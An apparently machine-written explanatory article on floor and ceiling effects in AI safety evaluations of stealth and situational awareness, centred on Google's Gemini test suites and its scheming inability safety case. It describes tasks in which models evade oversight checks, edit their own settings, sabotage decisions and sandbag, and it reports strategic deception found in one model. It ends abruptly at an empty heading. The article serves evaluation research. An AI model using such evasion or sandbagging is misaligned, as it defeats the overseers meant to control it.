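# Floor and ceiling effects in tests of AI stealth and situational awareness

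## What the tests measure and what floor and ceiling effects are

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that scores bunch near the minimum, and a ceiling effect, or saturation, when it is so easy that scores bunch near the maximum. Either way, the scores don't show real differences in ability. Psychologists and teachers have struggled with both effects for more than a century. They now matter to AI developers too, who rely on tests to find out whether a new model has dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, lists the main concerns: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behavior.

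Two of the abilities tested are stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to pursue an objective without raising its overseers' suspicion. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about itself and its deployment, such as which tools are available and what limits apply. A model would need both abilities to undermine human control covertly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three ways a model with the wrong goals might cause severe harm: sabotaging code, research and decisions. According to the report, these would require only basic situational awareness, but stealth comparable to that of the best humans.

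### Two example tasks

Google tests both abilities with a suite, a fixed set of tasks whose results it reports together. In a stealth task called "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model plays a customer support agent who must resolve as many tickets as possible. Rules set out the steps for each type of ticket. Breaking them saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them, so the model must understand how the checks work to get the best score.

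"Max Tokens" is a situational-awareness task. The model's settings severely limit how many tokens (word fragments) it can output at a time, and the task requires a longer output. The model succeeds only if it notices that its own settings are the obstacle and changes them. Google also has an easier version whose instructions include the need to edit the settings file, so the model doesn't have to work out what is limiting it. Google publishes no results for that version.

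Other situational-awareness tests consist of self-knowledge tasks, which measure what the model knows about itself or its circumstances, usually through questions with fixed answers.

### Ability and tendency

In Google's stealth tasks, the instructions give the model an objective to pursue unnoticed. The score therefore measures whether the model can act covertly when told to. It does not measure propensity, which is researchers' term for the model's tendency to act covertly on its own.

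A model can try to manipulate people more often without being measurably better at it. Google tests the two separately. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in an experiment with 610 people, Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between the two models in how far they changed participants' beliefs and behavior.

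The distinction matters for safety decisions, for example about deception. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational-awareness challenges. Google's judgment depends on these ability scores, so misreading them would directly undermine it.

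In a pilot risk report on its own models, Anthropic (2025) likewise argues two separate claims, that the models have weak deception abilities on complex tasks and that they lack consistent dangerous goals. It adds that it is not highly confident in its elicitation of these abilities, meaning the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget meant to draw out a model's best performance.

Testing ability is useful even when a model behaves well, because a bad tendency may surface only in rare situations and further training may change it. A model that cannot act covertly will not succeed at it, whatever its tendencies. But an ability score alone overstates the risk from a model that would never use the ability.

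### Floor, ceiling and dynamic range

A test's dynamic range is the span of ability over which a change in ability visibly changes the score. A bathroom scale has a dynamic range too. If it registers nothing below 5 kilograms and stops at 150, it shows zero for both a letter and a bag of sugar, and 150 for both a horse and a car. Extra weight changes the reading only between those limits, so the scale's dynamic range is 5 to 150 kilograms.

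The table applies this to three imaginary models and three suites of five tasks each. Abilities and task difficulties share one arbitrary scale, and a model solves every task with a difficulty at or below its ability.

| Model | Ability | Easy suite (difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | Matched suite (5, 15, 25, 35, 45) | Hard suite (70, 75, 80, 85, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
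| B | 20 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 40 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

A developer who built A, B and C in succession and ran only the hard suite would see no progress, although C has four times the ability of A. The easy suite would also show no progress, because all three would score at the top of the scale.

Real tasks rarely have such a sharp cut-off. A model near the limit of its ability succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so developers run a task many times and record the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. (Item response theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the chance of success depends on ability and difficulty.) Google used 50 attempts for nearly all the models in its stealth and situational-awareness tests.

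### Origins in psychological and educational testing

The terms "floor" and "ceiling" come from the testing of people, and much of the early work concerned gifted children. *Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992) traces the practice of giving children tests meant for older age groups to the psychologist Leta Hollingworth. In 1916 Hollingworth gave the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale to a boy aged eight years and four months. He passed everything intended for twelve-year-olds and much of the material above that level. Hollingworth concluded that the test did not have a high enough ceiling and that his IQ score of 187 was surely too low.

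Hansen compares the problem to measuring twelve-year-olds with a stick five feet long, which gives the same reading for a child of five feet and one of nearly seven, whereas a longer stick would tell them apart. Similarly, pupils who had all reached the 99th percentile on tests for their own grade spread out widely on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test: 2% scored between 200 and 300, 40% between 410 and 500, and 1% above 700. Warne (2012) reviewed the practice of giving pupils tests meant for older students and found that a higher ceiling was one of five reasons commonly given for it. Theory supported all five, but the strength of the empirical evidence varied.

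A ceiling can also hide improvement over time, which is the more serious problem for anyone tracking a trend. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, reanalyzed data from a memory test in which 96 young adults tried to recall twelve words on two occasions. The share with the maximum score rose from a third on the earlier occasion to 42% on the later one. The average rose by only 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant. When Wang and Li used a model that treats a score of twelve as "twelve or more", the estimated gain was 0.38 words, which was significant.

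Such a correction is limited because it assumes that true abilities follow a bell curve and uses the scores of people below the maximum to estimate the abilities of those who reached it. If every model scores zero on every task, there are no intermediate scores to base an estimate on.

Wang and Li point out that identical scores do not always indicate a floor or ceiling effect. For example, people who drink no alcohol score zero on a survey of drinking because their true value is zero. Similarly, models could all score zero on a stealth suite because they have no stealth ability, or because they have a fair amount but not enough to pass the easiest task.

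Whether a test has a ceiling also depends on who takes it. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* gives the example of the MMSE, a 30-point screening test for dementia. Healthy adults may all score near the top, so the test hardly distinguishes between them, though it was not designed to do so. Medical researchers often say that a floor or ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of respondents get the lowest or highest possible score, a rule of thumb that *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* also uses. The 15% threshold does not carry over to AI testing because the rule requires a large group of respondents, and an AI developer usually compares only a handful of models.

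### Early-warning evaluations and Google's thresholds

An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to show that a model is nearing the danger level, the level of ability at which, without further safeguards, severe harm can no longer be ruled out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has its own names for such levels. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a category Google added in April 2026, marks a heightened risk of significant but less than severe harm. An alert threshold lies slightly below a CCL, and crossing it signals that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment.

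Stealth and situational awareness share a single TCL. A model reaches it when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. In November 2025, Google used an almost identical definition for an exploratory CCL. Once a model reaches the TCL, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. At that stage it also considers the model's tendencies, and may accept a model that has the abilities if it is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make them dangerous.

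The framework provides for alert thresholds only before CCLs. Google also uses early-warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a TCL, but no formal alert threshold precedes the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Advance notice therefore depends heavily on whether scores rise visibly as models approach that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assessed CCLs and TCLs separately.

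### Where the range lies relative to the danger level

The same score can be reassuring or worthless, depending on where the suite's dynamic range lies. Suppose the danger level in the imaginary example is 60. The matched suite's difficulties run from 5 to 45, all below that level, and the hard suite's start at 70, above it. A suite with difficulties of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 would reach the danger level.

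| Position of the suite's range | Meaning of a zero | Meaning of a full score |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly below the danger level | The model is well short of the danger level | The model has outgrown the suite and may be on either side of the danger level |
| Reaching up to the danger level | The model is short of the danger level by at least the width of the range | The model is at the danger level or past it |
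| Wholly above the danger level | The model may be on either side of the danger level | The model is far past the danger level, and the warning came too late |

Another model, D, has an ability of 65, just past the danger level. It gets full marks on the matched suite and on the suite that reaches up to 60. On the hard suite it gets zero, the same as model A, which has an ability of 10. Anyone who took that zero as a sign of safety would be wrong about D and could not tell from the score.

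A suite whose tasks all fall below the danger level is still useful. Its scores rise as weak models improve, and a full score shows that harder tasks are needed, though this helps only if someone builds them before the next model arrives. These interpretations all assume that the score reflects what the model can do. Poor elicitation or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, can produce a zero however easy or hard the tasks are.

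Nobody knows exactly where the danger level lies, and it may differ between the two abilities. If Google is right that severe harm requires stealth like that of the best humans, a stealth suite has to include tasks that only very skilled people can do. A human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same tasks, is then a natural reference point. For situational awareness, a basic level is enough, so the suite has to include easy tasks. If it had only difficult ones, a model could score zero and still have reached the level that matters.

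Gemini 3 Pro scored near the ceiling on one of Google's cybersecurity test suites and at the floor on another. The older suite contains twelve hard challenges, each testing a single skill. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold for the cybersecurity CCL. Google had expected this suite to become too easy and had commissioned thirteen harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

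That inference is sound if a model at the CCL would complete at least one of the new challenges. If even the easiest challenge requires more ability than the CCL, a model could exceed the CCL and still score zero. And because the current model has a nearly full score on single skills and a zero on complete attacks, a successor could improve a good deal with little change in either headline count.

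## How Google's stealth and situational-awareness scores moved from 2025 to 2026

Google has run its stealth and situational-awareness suite on several generations of its Gemini models. In 2025 the models failed most of the tasks. In February 2026, situational-awareness scores rose sharply, but stealth scores looked flat. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

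### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers eleven situational-awareness tasks and five stealth tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded at eight of the eleven situational-awareness tasks. Its highest solve rate was 42%, on "Disabled Tool", where the model has to change its configuration to give itself more tools.

To assess stealth, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people who attempted the same tasks. The model solved "Decision Sabotage" about 44% of the time and "Oversight Pattern" about 35% of the time, which was similar to human performance. Its solve rates on the other three tasks were low. Google called the model's stealth moderate and its situational awareness poor, and said it often failed to find a credible strategy and sometimes struggled with long plans.

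With 50 attempts, a solve rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a successor that scored 30% or 45% might be no different in ability.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational-awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. Google DeepMind found no consistent gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro on this suite, although Gemini 3 Pro was clearly stronger than its predecessors in other fields, such as cybersecurity. It scored notably higher on two situational-awareness tasks, "Read Logs" and "Approved Directories", but lower on many others and much lower on "Oversight Pattern".

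Either the two abilities did not improve, or a floor effect hid the improvement. One finding in the same report lends some support to a floor effect. Outside testers judged Gemini 3 Pro better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, although it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. This suggests that at least one related ability improved while the stealth scores did not, but the evidence is weak because sabotage and stealth are different abilities.

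Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in the middle of the range on Oversight Pattern, so the task could show a change in either direction, and a floor effect cannot explain the later drop. Google does not say why a stronger model did worse. The score may depend partly on which strategy the model chooses, not only on how well it can carry one out.

The count of one in four is also hard to compare with earlier results, because the number of stealth tasks changed. Google's report mentions five stealth tasks in one place and four in others, and gives results for four. The missing task is probably Decision Sabotage, since the report names the other four. If so, Google left out the task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest stealth solve rate.

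Google's report also does not define what counts as solving a stealth or situational-awareness task. In its cybersecurity tests, Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts would get the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness tasks that no other model had solved consistently: Max Tokens, Context Size Mod and Oversight Frequency. It was inconsistent on the other situational-awareness tasks, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Google concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold.

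| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No success on 8 of 11 tasks; best solve rate 42% | Similar to humans on 2 of 5 tasks, low on 3 | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 of 11 tasks solved | 1 of 4 tasks solved | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Almost 100% on 3 tasks, inconsistent on the rest | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold |

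The design of the tasks probably contributed to the jump. In Max Tokens, the hard part is identifying the obstacle, after which editing the file is easy. A task like this has a narrow dynamic range, so its solve rate stays low while models gradually get better at reasoning about their situation, then climbs quickly once they are good enough. Scores on a suite of such tasks can barely change for several model releases and then rise sharply in one.

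Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which does more computing before answering. Google published no results on this suite for the same model without Deep Think, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra computing contributed. It is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did not solve the three tasks consistently either.

### The change from a CCL to a TCL

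In April 2026, before testing the next major model, Google changed the threshold. It had used two exploratory CCLs for instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about how to achieve a goal. The stricter one, Level 2, applied if Google could not rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control even while Google monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning.

In the new framework, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into the TCL, with almost the same wording, and dropped Level 2 without replacing it. The only CCLs left in this area concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. Google describes the TCL as a baseline above which risks from misaligned models may begin to arise, and the research CCLs as levels at which those risks may become severe.

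The same level of ability that once marked a possible risk of severe harm now marks a risk of significant harm. This is in some ways a relaxation, because Google requires a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) only for models that reach a CCL. Google has also dropped the alert threshold it applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

The new rules are firmer about acceptable risk, for which Google's old levels had no explicit criteria. Google may now release a model that reaches the TCL, or use it internally for high-risk work, only if safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or the model qualifies for the exception based on its tendencies. Google must also consider the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can continue developing the model without the safeguards.

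### Gemini 4 Argon

The summary of Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, describes the model as significantly more capable than previous Gemini models. Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the TCL. It said this indicated a potential for "undermining or evading human oversight". It used the same cautious wording for two CCLs, one for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons.

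Commentators also said that Argon beat the human baseline on all four stealth tests. If they are right, stealth scores rose a great deal in less than a year, since Gemini 3 Pro had solved only one of four tasks. On Oversight Pattern, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already performed about as well as people in 2025. A model that beats a human baseline may also still fall short of the best humans, the level Google considers necessary for severe harm.

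The size of the step from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon is hard to judge because a fair comparison would need the same tasks, pass marks and elicitation. Even before Argon, Google had reduced the number of stealth tasks, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different mode, and replaced its count of solved tasks with a description in words. Its conclusions about the two models also can't be placed on a single scale, because "below the alert threshold" refers to a CCL and "approaching" refers to a TCL. Still, Google had judged that each earlier model lacked the necessary abilities, and it did not say the same about Argon.

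*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by frontierrisk, a staff member at the research organization GovAI, had already criticized how Google defines the threshold. The post welcomed the introduction of TCLs but called this one "notably vague", because it was unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it. It also described this as arguably the most important TCL to get right.

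A model is at the TCL if Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control, and Google "cannot rule out" that Argon is approaching that level. Both statements depend on how much doubt Google is willing to tolerate, and neither includes a score that would settle the matter. The Argon report has a separate section on the TCL assessment, which partly answers the complaint about methods, but that section explains how Google assessed one model without setting a rule for assessing the next.

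### The inability argument

Google's low scores mattered because they supported a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Its subject was scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument does not try to show that a model has good goals, which is much harder. It tries to show that a model with bad goals would fail:

1. To cause severe harm covertly, a model needs both stealth comparable to that of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
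2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause such harm, even if its goals are bad.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that a model would need both abilities to do severe damage rests partly on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The premise that the model lacks one of these abilities rests on its test scores. It assumes that the tasks fairly represent the real ability and that the model does badly on them because it lacks that ability.

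A low score on either ability can support this argument, because the argument holds as long as a model lacks one of them. In 2025, Google relied mainly on situational awareness, saying in *Gemini 2.5* that the risk of severe harm was low because the models' situational awareness was limited. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth as moderate. By February 2026, situational awareness had improved and stealth had not, so the argument depended more on inadequate stealth. If Argon did beat people on every stealth test, that support has weakened too.

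The scores are much weaker evidence of how long the argument will hold. A model that fails a task may be far from solving it or very close, and even 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true solve rate of several percent. To predict when the argument will fail, Google would need to know how quickly the missing ability is improving, which it can't learn from a score near the floor.

According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical capability level. That assumption is reasonable if scores rise gradually. It is weaker for tasks like Max Tokens, which no model solved consistently until a single release solved it almost 100% of the time.

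### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on about four person-months spent examining the argument as it applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers praised Google for publishing the argument and for setting out its structure and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly, but they found serious problems with both premises.

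They doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

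These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, whereas Google's argument is about deliberate, covert harm. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But the CrowdStrike case does undermine the comparison with employees, because it shows that ordinary oversight can miss a change that does enormous damage. Someone trying to cause such damage might need some stealth, but not necessarily as much as the best humans have. Google acknowledged that AI models may work faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm and face weaker oversight.

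This objection affects the tests as well as the argument. If moderate stealth is enough to make a model dangerous, the danger level is lower than Google assumed, and every test in a stealth suite that only very skilled people can pass might require more stealth than that.

The reviewers also questioned whether basic situational awareness is the right minimum. The literature Google cited shows that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but in their view it does not show how much a model needs. A company may also give the model much of the relevant information, for example in its instructions, leaving it less to work out.

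Barrett and colleagues count the eleven situational-awareness tasks as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model must realize that it can succeed only by changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The researchers add that a model might understand its situation and still fail because it gives up too early or uses tools badly. Each task takes place in a single session, so the suite does not test awareness that builds up over many sessions.

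Gemini 3.1 Pro's results complicate this criticism. All three tasks that it solved almost every time appear to belong to the group of nine. If the nine measure one ability, the model seems to have it, and its failures on the rest of the nine must have some other cause. If they measure different abilities, the suite is broader than the reviewers thought. Either way, an average over all eleven tasks would hide why the model solves some reliably and not others, which is the most useful information.

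The reviewers also thought that only two of the five stealth tasks, Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion, meaningfully supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth. Failure at Strategic Rule Breaking might just reflect poor planning. They counted Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage as weak evidence against Google's claim. In Decision Sabotage, the models Google tested swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time, though the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. Dropping the task may therefore have made the suite a purer test of stealth, but it also removed a result that counted against Google's claim.

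Google had conceded that its human baselines were few and noisy, which limits what anyone can conclude from a report that a model beat the human baseline. It had also called its pass marks somewhat arbitrary, so a different pass mark could change the number of solved tasks without any change in the model.

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on these tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Some of the reviewers' demands go beyond what any test suite could provide. For example, they argue that behavioral tests alone can never give enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. But the gap between the two claims is a problem even for a reader with a lower standard.

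Google had little involvement in the review. It clarified the main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. Their complaint that nothing ruled out sandbagging applies less to Gemini 3 Pro, because Google checked that model's transcripts for it and found no examples. Google did find signs that the model had identified its environment as artificial.

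The reviewers also asked when the argument would stop applying. Google had limited it to immediate successors within four months, but had not named a measurable result that would end it sooner. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because developers are deliberately building many of the skills that help a model act covertly, such as planning, understanding its working environment and anticipating what people think. A useful AI agent needs these skills too. The reviewers wanted Google to state in the safety case, in advance, which behavior would invalidate it and which changes to a model or its deployment would require a new assessment.

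## Reading a near-zero score on stealth tasks

A model that fails a stealth task 50 times in a row may still succeed occasionally. Simple statistics can put an upper limit on its likely success rate and show how much improvement such a result could hide.

### What 50 failures establish

Let p be the model's true solve rate, the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the tester could run the task forever. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n.

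The tester wants the highest value of p that could still plausibly produce nothing but failures. By convention, "plausibly" means at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would fail all 50 attempts in about one test out of twenty, and a better model would do so less often.

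Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients. For 50 patients it gives 6%, close to the exact answer. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require this rule for setting an upper limit on the risk of an unobserved side effect. The rule works only for 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit for 50 failures rises to 8.8%.

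| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on solve rate (95% confidence) | Solve rate needed for an 80% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.16% |

Google DeepMind varied the number of attempts in its cybersecurity tests between 10 and 200, and said it used more for newer models to get a better signal on tasks with a low chance of success. The same reasoning applies to its stealth tasks, where it mostly used 50 attempts.

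Pooling several tasks gives a tighter bound on a model's average solve rate, but not on its solve rate for each task. If a model fails all 200 attempts at four tasks, 50 at each, the 95% upper confidence bound on its average solve rate is about 1.5%, but the bound for any one task is still about 5.8%.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a misleading instruction, a broken tool, refusal or sandbagging makes every attempt fail, the tester learns no more from 50 failures than from one.

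### How much progress a zero can hide

Suppose an older model solves a stealth task 0.1% of the time and its successor solves it 0.8% of the time, an eightfold improvement. In 50 attempts, the older model has a 95% chance of scoring zero (0.999^50) and the newer one has a 67% chance (0.992^50). Zero scores from both models are therefore very weak evidence that the ability has stopped growing.

Even a visible improvement can be hard to confirm. If one model scores zero in 50 attempts, the next needs at least six successes in 50 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. But one genuine success is enough to show that the new model can do the task at all.

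The danger posed by a model with a 0.8% solve rate depends partly on how its other attempts fail, which the solve rate doesn't show. If overseers catch the model every time it fails, it will almost certainly be caught on its first try. Now suppose a second model also succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, but overseers catch it in only 9.2%, and the remaining 90% fail unnoticed. Only 10% of its attempts end in success or detection, so if it can keep trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 0.8 divided by 10, or 8%, ten times its solve rate.

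### Why stealth tasks tend to sit at the floor

In a stealth task, a single suspicious action can fail the attempt, even if the model does everything else well. Some technical slips are much easier to fix than an action an overseer has noticed. Google's test software, for example, gives a model up to five tries to correct a badly formed command.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is the per-step chance raised to the tenth power. At 90% per step, that is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

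| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Chance of zero successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 74% |
| 70% | 3% | 24% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 35% | Below 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | Below 0.1% |

On a ten-step task, a model can improve from 50% to 60% reliability per step with little visible effect on its score, while an improvement from 80% to 90% raises the score by 24 points. A model that fails all 50 attempts might still get 75% of steps right, since that reliability corresponds to a solve rate of about 5.8%, the upper limit after 50 failures.

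Longer tasks make the effect stronger. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model that is 90% reliable on each step has an even chance of completing about seven steps. At 99% reliability the number rises to about 69, and at 99.5% to about 138. A test of single steps might easily miss the difference between 99% and 99.5%, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

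Measurements on real models broadly fit this picture. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzed 10,664 runs by AI agents and found that success fell geometrically as tasks got longer. It fell fastest on a task where one wrong early edit made every later step wrong. A stealth task can have the same structure if an early slip alerts the overseer.

### When the steps are not independent

The ten-step calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that success on one step does not affect the chance of success on the next. Neither assumption holds for real tasks, so the result can be too high or too low.

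- **Good and bad attempts.** Suppose a model chooses a good plan half the time, which gives it 95% reliability per step, and a bad plan the other half, which gives it 65%. Its average reliability is 80%, for which the simple calculation predicts 11% overall success. The true figure is 31%, because the good attempts succeed much more often than the average suggests.
- **One hard step.** If nine steps have a reliability of 99% and the tenth only 5%, the model completes the task less than 5% of the time, although its average reliability is 90%. Progress on the nine easy steps barely changes the score. A breakthrough on the hard one would push it above 90%.
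- **Recovery.** If a model with 80% reliability notices and repairs half its mistakes in time, its effective reliability is 90% and its overall success rises from 11% to 35%.

Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this risk might be roughly constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, reducing a 35% chance to 12%. The model fit well, which Ord took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, though he called the evidence only suggestive.

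Ord has since come to think that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the data behind this conclusion. If a suite mixes easy and hard tasks, attempts at the hard ones tend to end early, so the attempts still running later are mostly at easy tasks. The average risk then falls over time even if the risk within each task stays constant. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. A stealth suite with 50 attempts per task already provides the data for this if the testers record where each attempt failed.

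### How pass marks hide progress

Some stealth tasks, such as Strategic Rule Breaking, produce a score rather than a success or failure. Google charted its stealth results as normalized scores, but its headline figure was the number of tasks solved, which requires a cut-off score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how such a cut-off can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose the pass mark is 80 points and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 10. Four successive models average 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, so they pass about 0%, 0%, 2% and 50% of the time. The first three look almost the same, even though each averages 20 points more than the last.

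Converting solve rates into a count of solved tasks can add a second cut-off. If one success is enough for a task to count as solved, the result also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true solve rate of 2% would "solve" the task 18% of the time with 10 attempts, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. If the suite requires a high solve rate instead, a model could improve from 0% to 40% on a task without raising the count. A report that gives only the number of solved tasks leaves out most of the information about models near the floor.

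### Do sudden jumps come from the metric?

The same problem underlies a long dispute about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They defined the pattern as performance close to random guessing up to some critical size, followed by a rise well above it, and argued that nobody could have predicted the change by studying smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, early-warning evaluations would have little to detect until it was too late.

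A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a less worrying explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model's chance p of producing each correct token rises smoothly with its size. If an answer has L tokens and scores only when all are correct, accuracy is roughly p^L. As in the ten-step calculation, accuracy stays flat and then rises steeply, but the number of wrong tokens, roughly L(1 − p), falls steadily as p rises. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent but found that the approximation matched the published jumps.

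"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition problems. When the whole answer had to be right, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed correcting, the jump disappeared. Having too few test questions was also part of the problem, because with more questions even the smallest models did better than chance at getting the whole answer right.

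Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had reported there involved one of two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. They also created apparent jumps on purpose by requiring image classifiers to classify several images correctly to score at all. The same classifiers improved smoothly on single images. The paper claimed that some reported jumps came from the way researchers measured them, but not that real jumps are impossible.

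#### The replies

Wei replied that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he also wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smoother metrics could predict when the strict score would rise. He added that some tasks jumped even with partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, made a similar point about modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also criticized Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for identifying jumps, which would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% as a jump.

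A smoother metric can also measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of tokens needing correction was not closely related to whether the answer was right. That count improved at first and then leveled off. A stealth score that gave partial credit could have the same flaw if only the last step mattered.

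The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). He compared the strict metric to a one-meter hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agreed that this effect explains many sudden rises in model scores, but noted that real tasks often require several things to go right and that researchers may not know how to break them down until a model has solved them. Builders of stealth suites face the same difficulty when they decide which steps to measure.

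#### What later work found

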